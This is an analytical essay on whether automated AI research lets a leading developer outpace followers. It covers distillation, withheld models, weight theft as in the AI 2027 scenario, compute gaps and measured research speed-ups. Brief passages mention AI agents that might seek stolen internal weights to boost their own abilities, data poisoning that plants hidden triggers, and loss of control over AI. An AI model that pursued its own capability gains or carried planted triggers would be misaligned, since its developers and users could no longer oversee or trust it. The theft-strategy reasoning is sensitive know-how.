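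Fable had been on public sale for about three of the five weeks before K3 appeared. A large training run takes months, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. If Kratsios is right, the classifier against distillation failed within weeks of its introduction; if not, Moonshot came as close as it did without Fable's help. Either possibility is discouraging for a leader that hopes to sell its best model publicly while keeping rivals from using it.

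### The price of keeping a model in-house

Keeping the model off the market altogether would work better, but it is expensive. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), says developers earn back a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. A developer that waits four months could miss most of that period. Ball adds that companies are building $100 billion data centres assuming they can sell to the whole world.

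*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, or over $5 billion a month. Withholding one model would cost the company much less than that, because it could keep selling its older ones. But the loss would reduce the money available for chips, and more chips are the leader's best hope of pulling away.

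Withholding a model keeps its abilities scarce only if the other leading developers withhold comparable models too. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society, cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy access to, matched Mythos at hacking. If that is right, Anthropic gave up sales without keeping the ability scarce for long.

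Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model 15 weeks before the public did. They began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which has the same weights as the more capable Mythos 5 but more safeguards. A wait this long is not new. OpenAI took about seven months to release GPT-4 after finishing its main training run, although the two periods start at different stages of development.

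*Beware delaying public deployment* instead measures the delay for Mythos itself, which by late June had been in internal use for four months and was still unavailable to the public. This delay is more relevant to rivals, because the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos include the barrier to AI development. It also has no end date yet. In September Anthropic again released a general model and a restricted one, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

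Companies are still under pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company gave Fable 5 a very broad biology classifier, which blocked some harmless work, because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Governments can force a company to wait. The Trump administration revoked public access to Fable in June, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). But Fable was back on sale worldwide after two weeks, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

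Some people want leaders to share their best models instead of withholding them. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that the developer of the top model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it, according to Fortune (2026). The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that companies release a model able to automate research before using it for their own research. Either rule would remove the leader's head start in using its model for research. The essay concedes that rivals would distil such a model and use it to automate their research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. It still favours release, mainly because a small group with a secret and much better AI could become dangerous.

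No leading developer has accepted either rule, and companies have a growing reason to do the reverse. The AI copies that do a company's research need the same chips as the copies that serve its customers, so outside access should become more expensive or scarcer as the research becomes more valuable.

### What gets out anyway

Even if the leader withholds its best model, followers could still use the weaker models it sells. These may be good enough to automate a lot of research, and they improve whenever the leader replaces them. Access to them would therefore help followers more than access to released models does today, which mostly saves users some programming. The leader can cut off this access only by leaving the market, and even then its American competitors might keep selling their own models.

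Open-weight models are harder to withdraw than closed ones, and no classifier restricts what they do unless the user installs one. According to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. An open model able to do AI research would speed up every follower at once.

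How much this would help depends on how far open models trail the leader's. They are about four months behind on public benchmarks, but *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, although the essay says several of them are not fully private. With a gap of eight to ten months, open models would keep followers close to one another but not to the leader.

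Automation might also lead developers to stop releasing open models just when those models became most useful. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of preferring closed releases, and that Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, has wavered. Automated research would strengthen the motive to stop publishing, because a follower with a good research model could use it to overtake other followers.

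Of the ways know-how reaches followers, staff moves are the one automation is most likely to restrict. Human researchers carry know-how between companies, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but AI systems don't change employers. Once AI systems do most of the research, people may know the outline of a method without the details. But someone who directs a thousand AI researchers sees the results of a thousand projects, and could take a great deal to a new employer. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Chinese followers already gain little know-how this way because, as Epoch observes, most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

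The leaders, at least, will probably publish less as well, because they have less to gain from sharing a method when their own models can exploit it immediately. Graylin notes that Chinese developers still publish detailed papers with each major release. Those papers help other followers keep up, though the leader reads them too.

Followers also gain from learning that something is possible. Epoch calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many athletes broke once one had shown it could be done. A follower that knows a goal is within reach can spend its whole budget on it. Automation amplifies the effect, because the follower can assign large numbers of AI researchers to the same goal. Withholding a model doesn't prevent this if the leader announces what the model can do, as Anthropic did when it described Mythos Preview in a 244-page document while refusing to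 sell it. To stop the news from spreading, a leader would have to hide its results entirely, even from investors and the government's testers.

Companies also leak secrets by accident. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, and notes that Anthropic accidentally released the full source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither event gave anyone the weights.

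### Copying at machine speed

Kokotajlo's original argument for a runaway leader assumed that secrets would leak only slightly faster than they do now. That assumption leaves out how long a follower takes to use a leak. A rumour about a new training method is of little use until somebody turns it into working code, and a follower's automated researchers might write that code much faster than people can.

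There is good evidence for the coding part. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports on the agents leading companies use internally in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). It found that where progress is easy to check, these agents complete software projects, such as reimplementations, that would take human experts days or weeks. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, a more speculative essay, predicts that automation will cut some work on combining AI components from months to days.

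A follower can't check a new training method quickly, because it has to train a model and see whether the model improves. Suppose that copying an advance takes seven months today, four to work out the method and three for the training run. If AI researchers worked out the method ten times as fast, the total would fall to about three and a half months. Making them a hundred times as fast would save less than two more weeks.

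The agents METR tested were also significantly weaker at strategic judgement. A follower needs judgement to decide which rumours are true and which of a leader's many tricks matter most. Experienced engineers have a feel for why a system works that they couldn't get from reading its code. A follower's agents will usually be worse still, because METR tested the leaders' agents. Faster copying therefore seems likely to shorten the lag by months at most, unless training runs become much shorter too. Because the lag is about eight months, that would still be a large change, and it would reduce the maximum benefit of delaying theft.

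### Obstacles that slow everyone

Followers would find it easier to keep up if something other than the supply of researchers limited the leader's progress. For example, Phil Trammell argues in an essay listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page that the need to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results might still slow down millions of virtual researchers.

This would favour followers, because the leader's extra copies would be less useful. Suppose doubling the number of copies makes research only about 40% faster. Ten times as many copies would then make it about three times as fast, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would need about three years, instead of ten, to make the progress the leader made in one. The follower would still fall behind if it had nothing else to rely on.

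Time-consuming steps affect leaders and followers more equally. If a training run takes three months however clever the researchers are, both must wait three months for each new model. The same is true of laboratory experiments and of safety tests that need months of real use. These steps slow the leader and keep the capability gap from growing quickly, but they don't eliminate the follower's time lag, because the follower has to go through them too.

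A shortage of compute slows everyone, but it slows followers more because they have less. If compute limits automated research, we should therefore expect slower progress overall and a longer lag for Chinese developers. A shortage of data could instead help followers catch up. A leader that has run out of useful text must pay for new examples or have its models produce them, while a follower can get some of the benefit through distillation. Critics who say that compute and data will prevent an explosion are often right that progress would be slower, but their argument suggests that followers would keep up only if the scarce resource is equally scarce for both sides or easier to copy than to make.

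### How large a lead would have to be

Even if followers fell somewhat further behind, the leader might not gain much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. They think a decisive advantage may take a large lead, such as level 30 against level 15, rather than the one-level lead that advocates of a race tend to assume would be enough at some point. Military strength, for instance, may depend mainly on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, which a slightly better AI can't quickly produce.

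They also think such a large lead would be hard to get. They cite Brundage and Werner's argument that more compute and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They concede that better algorithms might escape this limit and describe their conclusions as tentative.

But as research speeds up, the same lag covers more levels. If a level takes eight months today and research became 15 times as fast, a follower still eight months behind would be 15 levels behind, the same difference as in their example. So a short lag is harmless only if progress stays fairly slow or the lag shrinks as progress speeds up. Whitfill's argument gives a reason to expect the lag to shrink, but only while leaders keep selling models that are good at research.

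Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond differently to the prospect of an intelligence explosion. They argue that very fast development makes people more likely to lose control of AI, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage over anyone. This is a good reason for the leader to be careful, but it doesn't show that followers would be close behind.

Graylin argues from history that technological monopolies don't last, citing, for example, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years. That is six times the present lag in AI, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. It does support the narrower point that the United States, when it alone had the most powerful weapon in the world, did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

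Graylin also doubts that a lead in models quickly becomes a lead in military power. The American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old. Graylin says China's government agencies face far fewer such delays. Even if the follower's models were eight months behind, the leader's slower approval process could leave its soldiers with the older model. This is a serious objection to treating benchmark scores as military strength, though a government that believed it had a decisive system could waive its own rules. Graylin estimates the lag between models at two to three months, which is shorter than most independent measurements support.

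Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country about to lose might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and might also steal the leader's weights. Better security would do little against bombing, but it could delay the theft.

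## The case that stolen weights would become a follower's only way to keep pace

Followers stay close to the leader today because they can rent its models, train their own models on the outputs, and learn its methods. If the leader automates its research and keeps its best model for its own staff, followers may lose most of these options just as progress speeds up. Some analysts conclude that a follower would then have to steal the weights or fall behind. A model able to do AI research would probably be unusually valuable to a thief, but it is less clear that the thief could use it to keep up.

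### Why a research-capable model is worth more to a thief

Someone who steals a chatbot saves the cost of training it, and can then use it, sell it or study it. The theft helps them much less with building the next one. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness argued that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China.

Aschenbrenner most feared a later theft, when an American company had an automated AI researcher and was about to start an intelligence explosion. Even if China had been far behind, it could immediately put copies of the stolen model to work on AI research and start its own explosion. "Any lead the US had would vanish," Aschenbrenner wrote. Even if the United States stayed just ahead, its lead might be a month or two instead of a year or two, which would leave no time to make the new systems safe.

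IFP made a similar prediction in August 2026, when a model that could run the whole process of AI research was much closer. If an American company trains one, IFP expects foreign adversaries to make its weights a priority target, because they could use them to automate the training of their own models. It also expects the weights of internal models to attract rival companies and even AI agents trying to improve their own abilities.

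The thief gets a workforce that can help build the next model. This weakens the rule that delaying a theft can gain no more than the follower's lag. The rule treats the time the follower needs to build an equally good model by itself as fixed, but a stolen research model shortens that time for every later model. If a follower's next model needs eight months of research and the stolen copies triple the speed of that research, it takes less than three months. Delaying the theft would therefore also protect the leader's advantage in models that nobody has built yet.

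Withholding a model gives rivals another reason to steal it. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team working on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing American AI had been limited until recently. His written testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), gave hacking as the main reason for the change. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos now offer a tactical advantage, and because Anthropic did not sell Mythos, China would have to steal it even to find out what it could do. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, applied similar reasoning to models that companies use internally for research. It warned that Chinese hackers might end up knowing more about these models than American officials did.

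### The theft in AI 2027

The most detailed account of such a theft is AI 2027, a fictional month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and presented the scenario as one of many possible futures.

OpenBrain builds a series of models that speed up its search for better algorithms. In early 2026 Agent-1 makes this research 50% faster, and China could speed up its own by nearly as much if it stole the weights. But China's leaders suspect that they will get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. Instead of stealing Agent-1 now, they wait for a better model, at the risk that they will no longer be able to reach it. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research.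 OpenBrain decides not to release it, and China steals it in February.

By August DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and is training it further, but it is progressing at only about half OpenBrain's pace. With AI, DeepCent does algorithmic research 10 times as fast as people could without it, while OpenBrain does it 25 times as fast. In the scenario, this is mainly because OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%, even after the Chinese government has pooled almost all of the country's chips.

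The theft cuts DeepCent's lag from about six months to two, but the capability gap still grows because OpenBrain's research speeds up. Just before the theft, OpenBrain's research was running at two to three times the unaided human speed, so a six-month lag represented about 12 to 18 months of human research. Over the summer it runs at 10 to 25 times the unaided human speed, so a two-month lag represents 20 to 50 months.

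The stolen weights only partly explain the shorter lag. Chinese spies also pass on the design of Agent-3, OpenBrain's next model, and plans for Agent-4, and pooling the country's chips must help too. DeepCent doesn't depend on another theft either. It has to train its own models from August, and in October it is still two months behind. So even in the scenario, stolen weights give a large one-off boost to a follower that has other ways to keep going.

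The authors chose all these numbers, so the scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for their milestones, though their median dates were somewhat later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

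That second update found the scenario's six-month Chinese lag about right, and its 12% Chinese share of the world's AI compute still reasonable. The chapter "China Wakes Up" has held up worse. In it, China's government starts merging the country's AI companies in mid-2026 and puts their chips into one project. The update disclaims expertise on China but says that news of such a merger would probably have come out by now. It also doubts that the leading American companies have reached the security level the scenario gave them, although it judges their protection of weights less harshly than their security in general. Stealing weights from the real leader may therefore be easier than stealing them from OpenBrain, though the likeliest thief is less organised than DeepCent.

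China may also have different priorities. According to Lohn, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, including ones that can improve themselves, while China is trying to spread cheap, good-enough models as widely as possible. China's government blocks American AI services, and in April the American commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the AI chips that looser export rules allowed it to buy. A government with these priorities might steal a model to use for hacking long before it stole one to use for research. But priorities can change quickly, and a visible intelligence explosion in America would give China a strong reason to change its own.

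### How many researchers a thief could run

Copies of a stolen model need chips to run and more chips to test their ideas. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 in June 2027. The copies use only 6% of OpenBrain's compute, and their experiments use another 25%.

Suppose a thief had the same model and a tenth of OpenBrain's compute. If it divided its compute in the same way, it could run 25,000 copies. To match OpenBrain's 250,000, it would have to spend 60% of its compute on running them. Even if it used all the rest for experiments, serving no customers and training no new models, it would have only about a sixth as much compute for experiments as OpenBrain.

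Twenty-five thousand expert researchers would still transform any AI company. Dean (2025) estimated in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that the leading Chinese developer had about 200 staff in 2024. A thief short of chips would therefore gain an enormous amount of labour, and would be held back more by a shortage of experiments than by a shortage of copies.

The AI Futures Project estimates that if a company had a thousand times as many researchers, with every new one as good as the best humans, but no more compute, its progress would be only 25 times as fast. The researchers would have to queue for chips to test their ideas. If the same relationship holds at smaller scales, a thief running a tenth as many copies of the model as the company would progress about a third as fast, and more slowly still if it also had less compute for experiments.

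These numbers are rough, and the thousandfold estimate comes from a model because nobody has run such a company. They still help distinguish how much a theft speeds up the thief, which depends on the quality of the stolen AI model, from how far the thief still falls behind the leader, which depends on the difference in chips. A theft could make a follower several times faster without letting it keep pace.

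The United States has far more AI chips than China, although estimates of the gap vary. IFP estimates that the United States has access to about ten times as much AI compute. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, a fivefold gap.

IFP estimates that America and its allies can make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, and it blames American policy for the gap in access being only tenfold. It says the government has approved some chip sales, has done too little about smuggling, does not stop foundries such as TSMC from making chips for possible Chinese front companies, and lets Chinese companies rent the best chips through cloud services. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's newest chips in Thailand. IFP thinks that if the United States cut off these sources, its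 advantage could exceed a hundredfold. A thief would then have a tenth as many chips as it has now to run the stolen AI researchers on.

Rented chips may also be less useful to a thief than to an honest follower. Moonshot could openly train its own model in Thailand, but a company that ran stolen weights there would put the evidence on someone else's machines, in a country where American investigators might get help.

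However, a tenfold gap in compute between America and China need not mean a tenfold gap between the leading company and the thief. American chips are spread among several competing companies. The AI Futures Project expected the leading one to hold 15% to 20% of the world's compute, or a fifth to a quarter of America's. It also expected China to put two-thirds of its chips into one project. If both happened, a tenfold national gap would leave the leader with only three or four times as much compute as the thief. China has shown no sign of concentrating its chips this way yet, and while they remain divided among many companies, each company has less compute to set against the leader's than a single project would.

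A thief could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one that needs less compute to run. The Cipher Brief calls this "take and transfer" and describes it as a way around American limits on chips. Distillation should work better with stolen weights than through a customer's account, because the weights also give the thief the model's full output probabilities. If the smaller model needed a tenth of the compute, the thief could run ten times as many copies. But each copy would be worse at research, and the experiments would still need as much compute as before.

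### How quickly a stolen copy ages

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so DeepCent's stolen copy is out of date by the next day. Within about a month, OpenBrain has Agent-3, while DeepCent is still working out how to run Agent-2 efficiently. If a thief needs two months to do that and the leader replaces its model every four months, the thief loses half the time in which its copy would have matched the leader's best model.

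The thief can use its copy to make better models, but it falls behind again if each step takes it longer than it took the leader. If each step takes three times as long, the thief will be eight months behind a year after the theft. To stay closer to the leader than today's followers are, it would have to steal new weights about once a year.

Repeating the theft could be much harder. After Agent-2 is stolen, the White House sends military and intelligence staff to join OpenBrain's security team, and by August some of China's leaders are discussing whether to get into a data centre physically. China hesitated to steal Agent-1 for the same reason. A thief that expects only one chance wants the newest model it can get, ideally one just good enough to do most of the research itself. Stealing too early would alert the leader for only a modest speed-up, but security may improve while the thief waits.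 Delaying the theft by even a few months could matter more to such a thief than to one that can steal again whenever it likes.

Stolen weights may become outdated more slowly than the scenario suggests. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrects an earlier version of its forecasting model, which left out the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from new algorithms. With the correction, an intelligence explosion takes somewhat longer. If the leader needs three months to train each new model, a stolen copy of the newest one could match the leader's best for up to three months, however many discoveries the leader makes in the meantime. But the thief would not have those discoveries, which the leader would build into its next model.

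The ageing of stolen weights also matters less to a thief with a more modest goal than keeping pace, because a stolen research model does as much work a year after the theft as on the first day. Aschenbrenner thought one theft would be all China needed to automate its research and go on to build superintelligence. That could be right even if China got there well after the United States. The theft would give China its own intelligence explosion, but wouldn't necessarily let it keep pace.

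### What the weights leave out

Besides the finished model, a developer that wants to train a successor needs training code, data, tasks for the model to practise on, and the many discoveries that make training work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts these discoveries with weights, which a thief can take as a single digital object. The discoveries are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, although someone can sometimes pass one on in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen.

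Lohn illustrates this with the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. They are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. That experience is more useful to steal than the blueprints.

Missing know-how is less of an obstacle in AI than in chip-making. China cannot yet make those chip-making machines, but several Chinese companies already train models a few months behind the best in the world, so they must have most of the know-how. A model that can do research could supply some of the rest, perhaps by writing training code or rediscovering a method from a hint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI could also provide the expertise a thief needs to host a stolen model. Lohn adds that companies are writing down their institutional knowledge for AI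 agents to use, which puts more of it in files that a hacker can copy. Automation may therefore close much of the gap between having a model and knowing how to make the next one.

A follower could steal methods instead of weights, which is the bigger problem for the claim that it would have to steal weights. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner called stealing methods probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and estimated that algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much as having ten to 100 times more compute. Even a tenfold gain would make up for IFP's tenfold gap in chips, unless the leader used the same methods on its own larger stock.

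Methods are also much easier to take than weights. Dean estimates that a spy could pass on important insights in a kilobyte of text a month, while taking the weights within a month would require moving about two terabytes. Dean describes the second as about a million times larger, but by these figures it is about two billion times larger. About 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to its insights when Dean was writing in 2025, and many of them could probably reproduce them from memory after moving to a competitor. The AI Futures Project thinks that this constant leaking, and what companies learn from one another's papers and products, explain why all the big developers are within a year or so of each other.

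Automation might slow the leaks, because a company needs to tell fewer people about its research if AI does most of it. Dean expects the number of people with access to the most important insights to fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to around 100 by the end of 2027. But Dean still expects companies to find secrets harder to protect than weights. In the scenario, one spy keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing for six months after China's only successful theft of weights, and OpenBrain can't fully protect its secrets until 2028, after it has secured its weights. If Dean is right, weights are one of the first things a follower would lose access to. For stolen weights to be its only way to keep pace, the leader would have to protect its ideas while its weights could still be stolen.

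Weights have one advantage over methods for a follower short of chips, because stealing them also gives the follower the results of the leader's spending on compute. A follower that steals only a method still has to train a model with it, and may not have enough compute to do so. The most dangerous thief would have both the weights and the methods, as DeepCent does for several months.

A thief would also have to trust the stolen models to do its research. Lohn thinks that China's government worries that foreign models may carry hidden triggers or their designers' views. American researchers have shown that as few as 250 planted documents in the training data can give a model such a trigger, and code that leaked from Anthropic included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. These risks matter less to someone who steals a chatbot and can check its answers. A thief who lets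 stolen copies write the training code for its own next models could pass a hidden fault on to all of them, and checking the code would be slow if the copies were better researchers than the thief's own staff.

### If nobody can stop the theft

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also assume that states can steal weights, but they use this to argue against racing. They reason that if AI companies can't keep out a well-resourced state, no country is likely to gain a huge lead, because its competitors may always catch up by stealing its latest model, provided they are skilled enough to use and improve it. A country that races ahead under these conditions takes on all the dangers of haste but shares the benefits with its competitors.

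Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum predict much the same outcome that Aschenbrenner fears. He concludes that the United States must secure its weights before an intelligence explosion begins, and they conclude that it should not count on winning an AI race. Both conclusions could be right, since a country that has not secured its weights has good reason not to race. Which advice is more useful depends largely on whether companies and governments can secure the weights in time.

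Stolen weights would not always let a competitor keep up, because a theft makes the two sides' models equal but leaves their chips as unequal as before. If the leader has ten times as much compute, the thief draws level for a short time and then starts to fall behind again. Repeated thefts would therefore interrupt the leader's lead but not eliminate it. Russia is an extreme case in the scenario. Its spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets, but it can do little with them because it has no large AI project of its own.

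Stealing weights would therefore be a follower's only way to keep pace under fairly narrow conditions. The leader would have to block the follower's other ways of keeping up, including leaks of the leader's methods, and the follower would need enough chips to keep pace once it had the model. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and no help from diffusion, it would probably still fall behind after a single theft, but more slowly.

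A smaller gap in computing power would make the same theft much more dangerous. Aschenbrenner worried that China might build more than the United States, in which case equal models could be enough for it to win. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to IFP, but it lacks the chips to match. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls as loosely as it has. If China stole a research-capable model then, it could run far more copies and test far more of their ideas than if it stole one in 2027.

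## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

A research-capable model is worth stealing only if it makes research much faster. Whether followers can keep up also depends on the size of the speed-up, because a leader can't pull away with tools that save its staff an hour a day. Published figures range from a 20% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, mainly because they measure different things.

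Some estimates measure how many research tasks AI systems can do, others how much more researchers get done with AI, and others how much faster the models improve. The gains tend to shrink from each measure to the next. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work still takes 55% as long as before, so the researcher gets less than twice as much done. Model progress speeds up by even less, because it also depends on chips, and faster researchers don't create more of those.

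### Tasks that AI systems can finish

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

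Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use on problems such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

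OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete work its own researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

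These rates are lower than METR's results would suggest, since a model with a 27-hour horizon should finish most four-hour tasks. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, and a working researcher's requests often have neither. OpenAI's figures are therefore probably the better guide to how much of the job AI can do unaided. At a 46% success rate, agents working alone on projects of five such tasks in a row would complete about one project in fifty.

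IFP describes two experiments in which Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers. In one, a long-running experiment, the models now clearly outperform people given the same time at making AI training run faster. In the other, models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. IFP puts the improvement at 97% for the models and 23% for the researchers. Two people are a small comparison group, and both experiments gave the models a score to improve. Anthropic has also reported rapid progress over eight months on open-ended problems from its technical staff's work, where the model has to choose its own approach. Other tests have become too easy to be informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that asks AI systems to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left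 to improve 15 months later.

### What researchers get done

A randomised trial would be the cleanest way to measure researchers' output. METR ran one in early 2025, and AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20%. It began a larger trial that August with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. A growing number of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, which would make the tools look less useful than they were. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

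No later trial has replaced it, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and from records of how much people use AI. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report in May, thought the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people answer such questions poorly. (In the 2025 trial, the slower programmers believed that AI had sped them up.)

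Records show that AI use at OpenAI has grown very fast. The company's median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that agents' total running time was less than the staff's own working time until June, but by mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

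eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not how much research they get done. For each eight-hour human workday, agents run for a combined total of about 25 hours, many of them in parallel and some started by other agents. Time spent on a dead end counts the same as time spent finding a better training method.

Experiments are closer to the product of research. In August, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher who runs them reached a record, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so AI can't explain all of the increase. People also still steer the agents a lot. Over the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote.

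### How fast the models improve

The pace of improvement matters most for the debate about leaders and followers. In August, IFP found the evidence on this divided. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had begun a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.

Both rely on versions of Epoch's Capabilities Index, and the trend on Epoch's own version had already become steeper once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data from four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted the following months. Three of the four measures had accelerated, including Epoch's index and METR's time horizon. A pair of straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the models before them. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year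 on the index since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The steeper line began long before agents did much of the companies' research, so a new way of training is a better explanation for it than automation. If automation had since added a large speed-up, the line should have bent upwards again, but it has stayed straight.

Anthropic's index uses both internal and public benchmarks, and its result depends on which model is taken as the start of the new trend. Anthropic put growth at 28.8 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate, if the trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and at 67.4 points a year, 4.3 times the earlier rate, if it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6. Both results depended heavily on one exceptional model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, a weaker model, scored only about one point above the old trend.

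In November METR published a more thorough study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

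METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes overall that models are improving about twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR also tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI's share of the increase from 1 to 1.9 would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

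Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could describe the kinds of data it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not publish the data itself. Readers can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR for the 80% figure.

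Part of the disagreement with Epoch comes from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. That is much harder to argue when Anthropic's internal models are included, because they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of the company's earlier system cards, to 1.9. Epoch has no scores for those models, so the two sets of results are compatible if Anthropic has sped up by more than its releases so far show.

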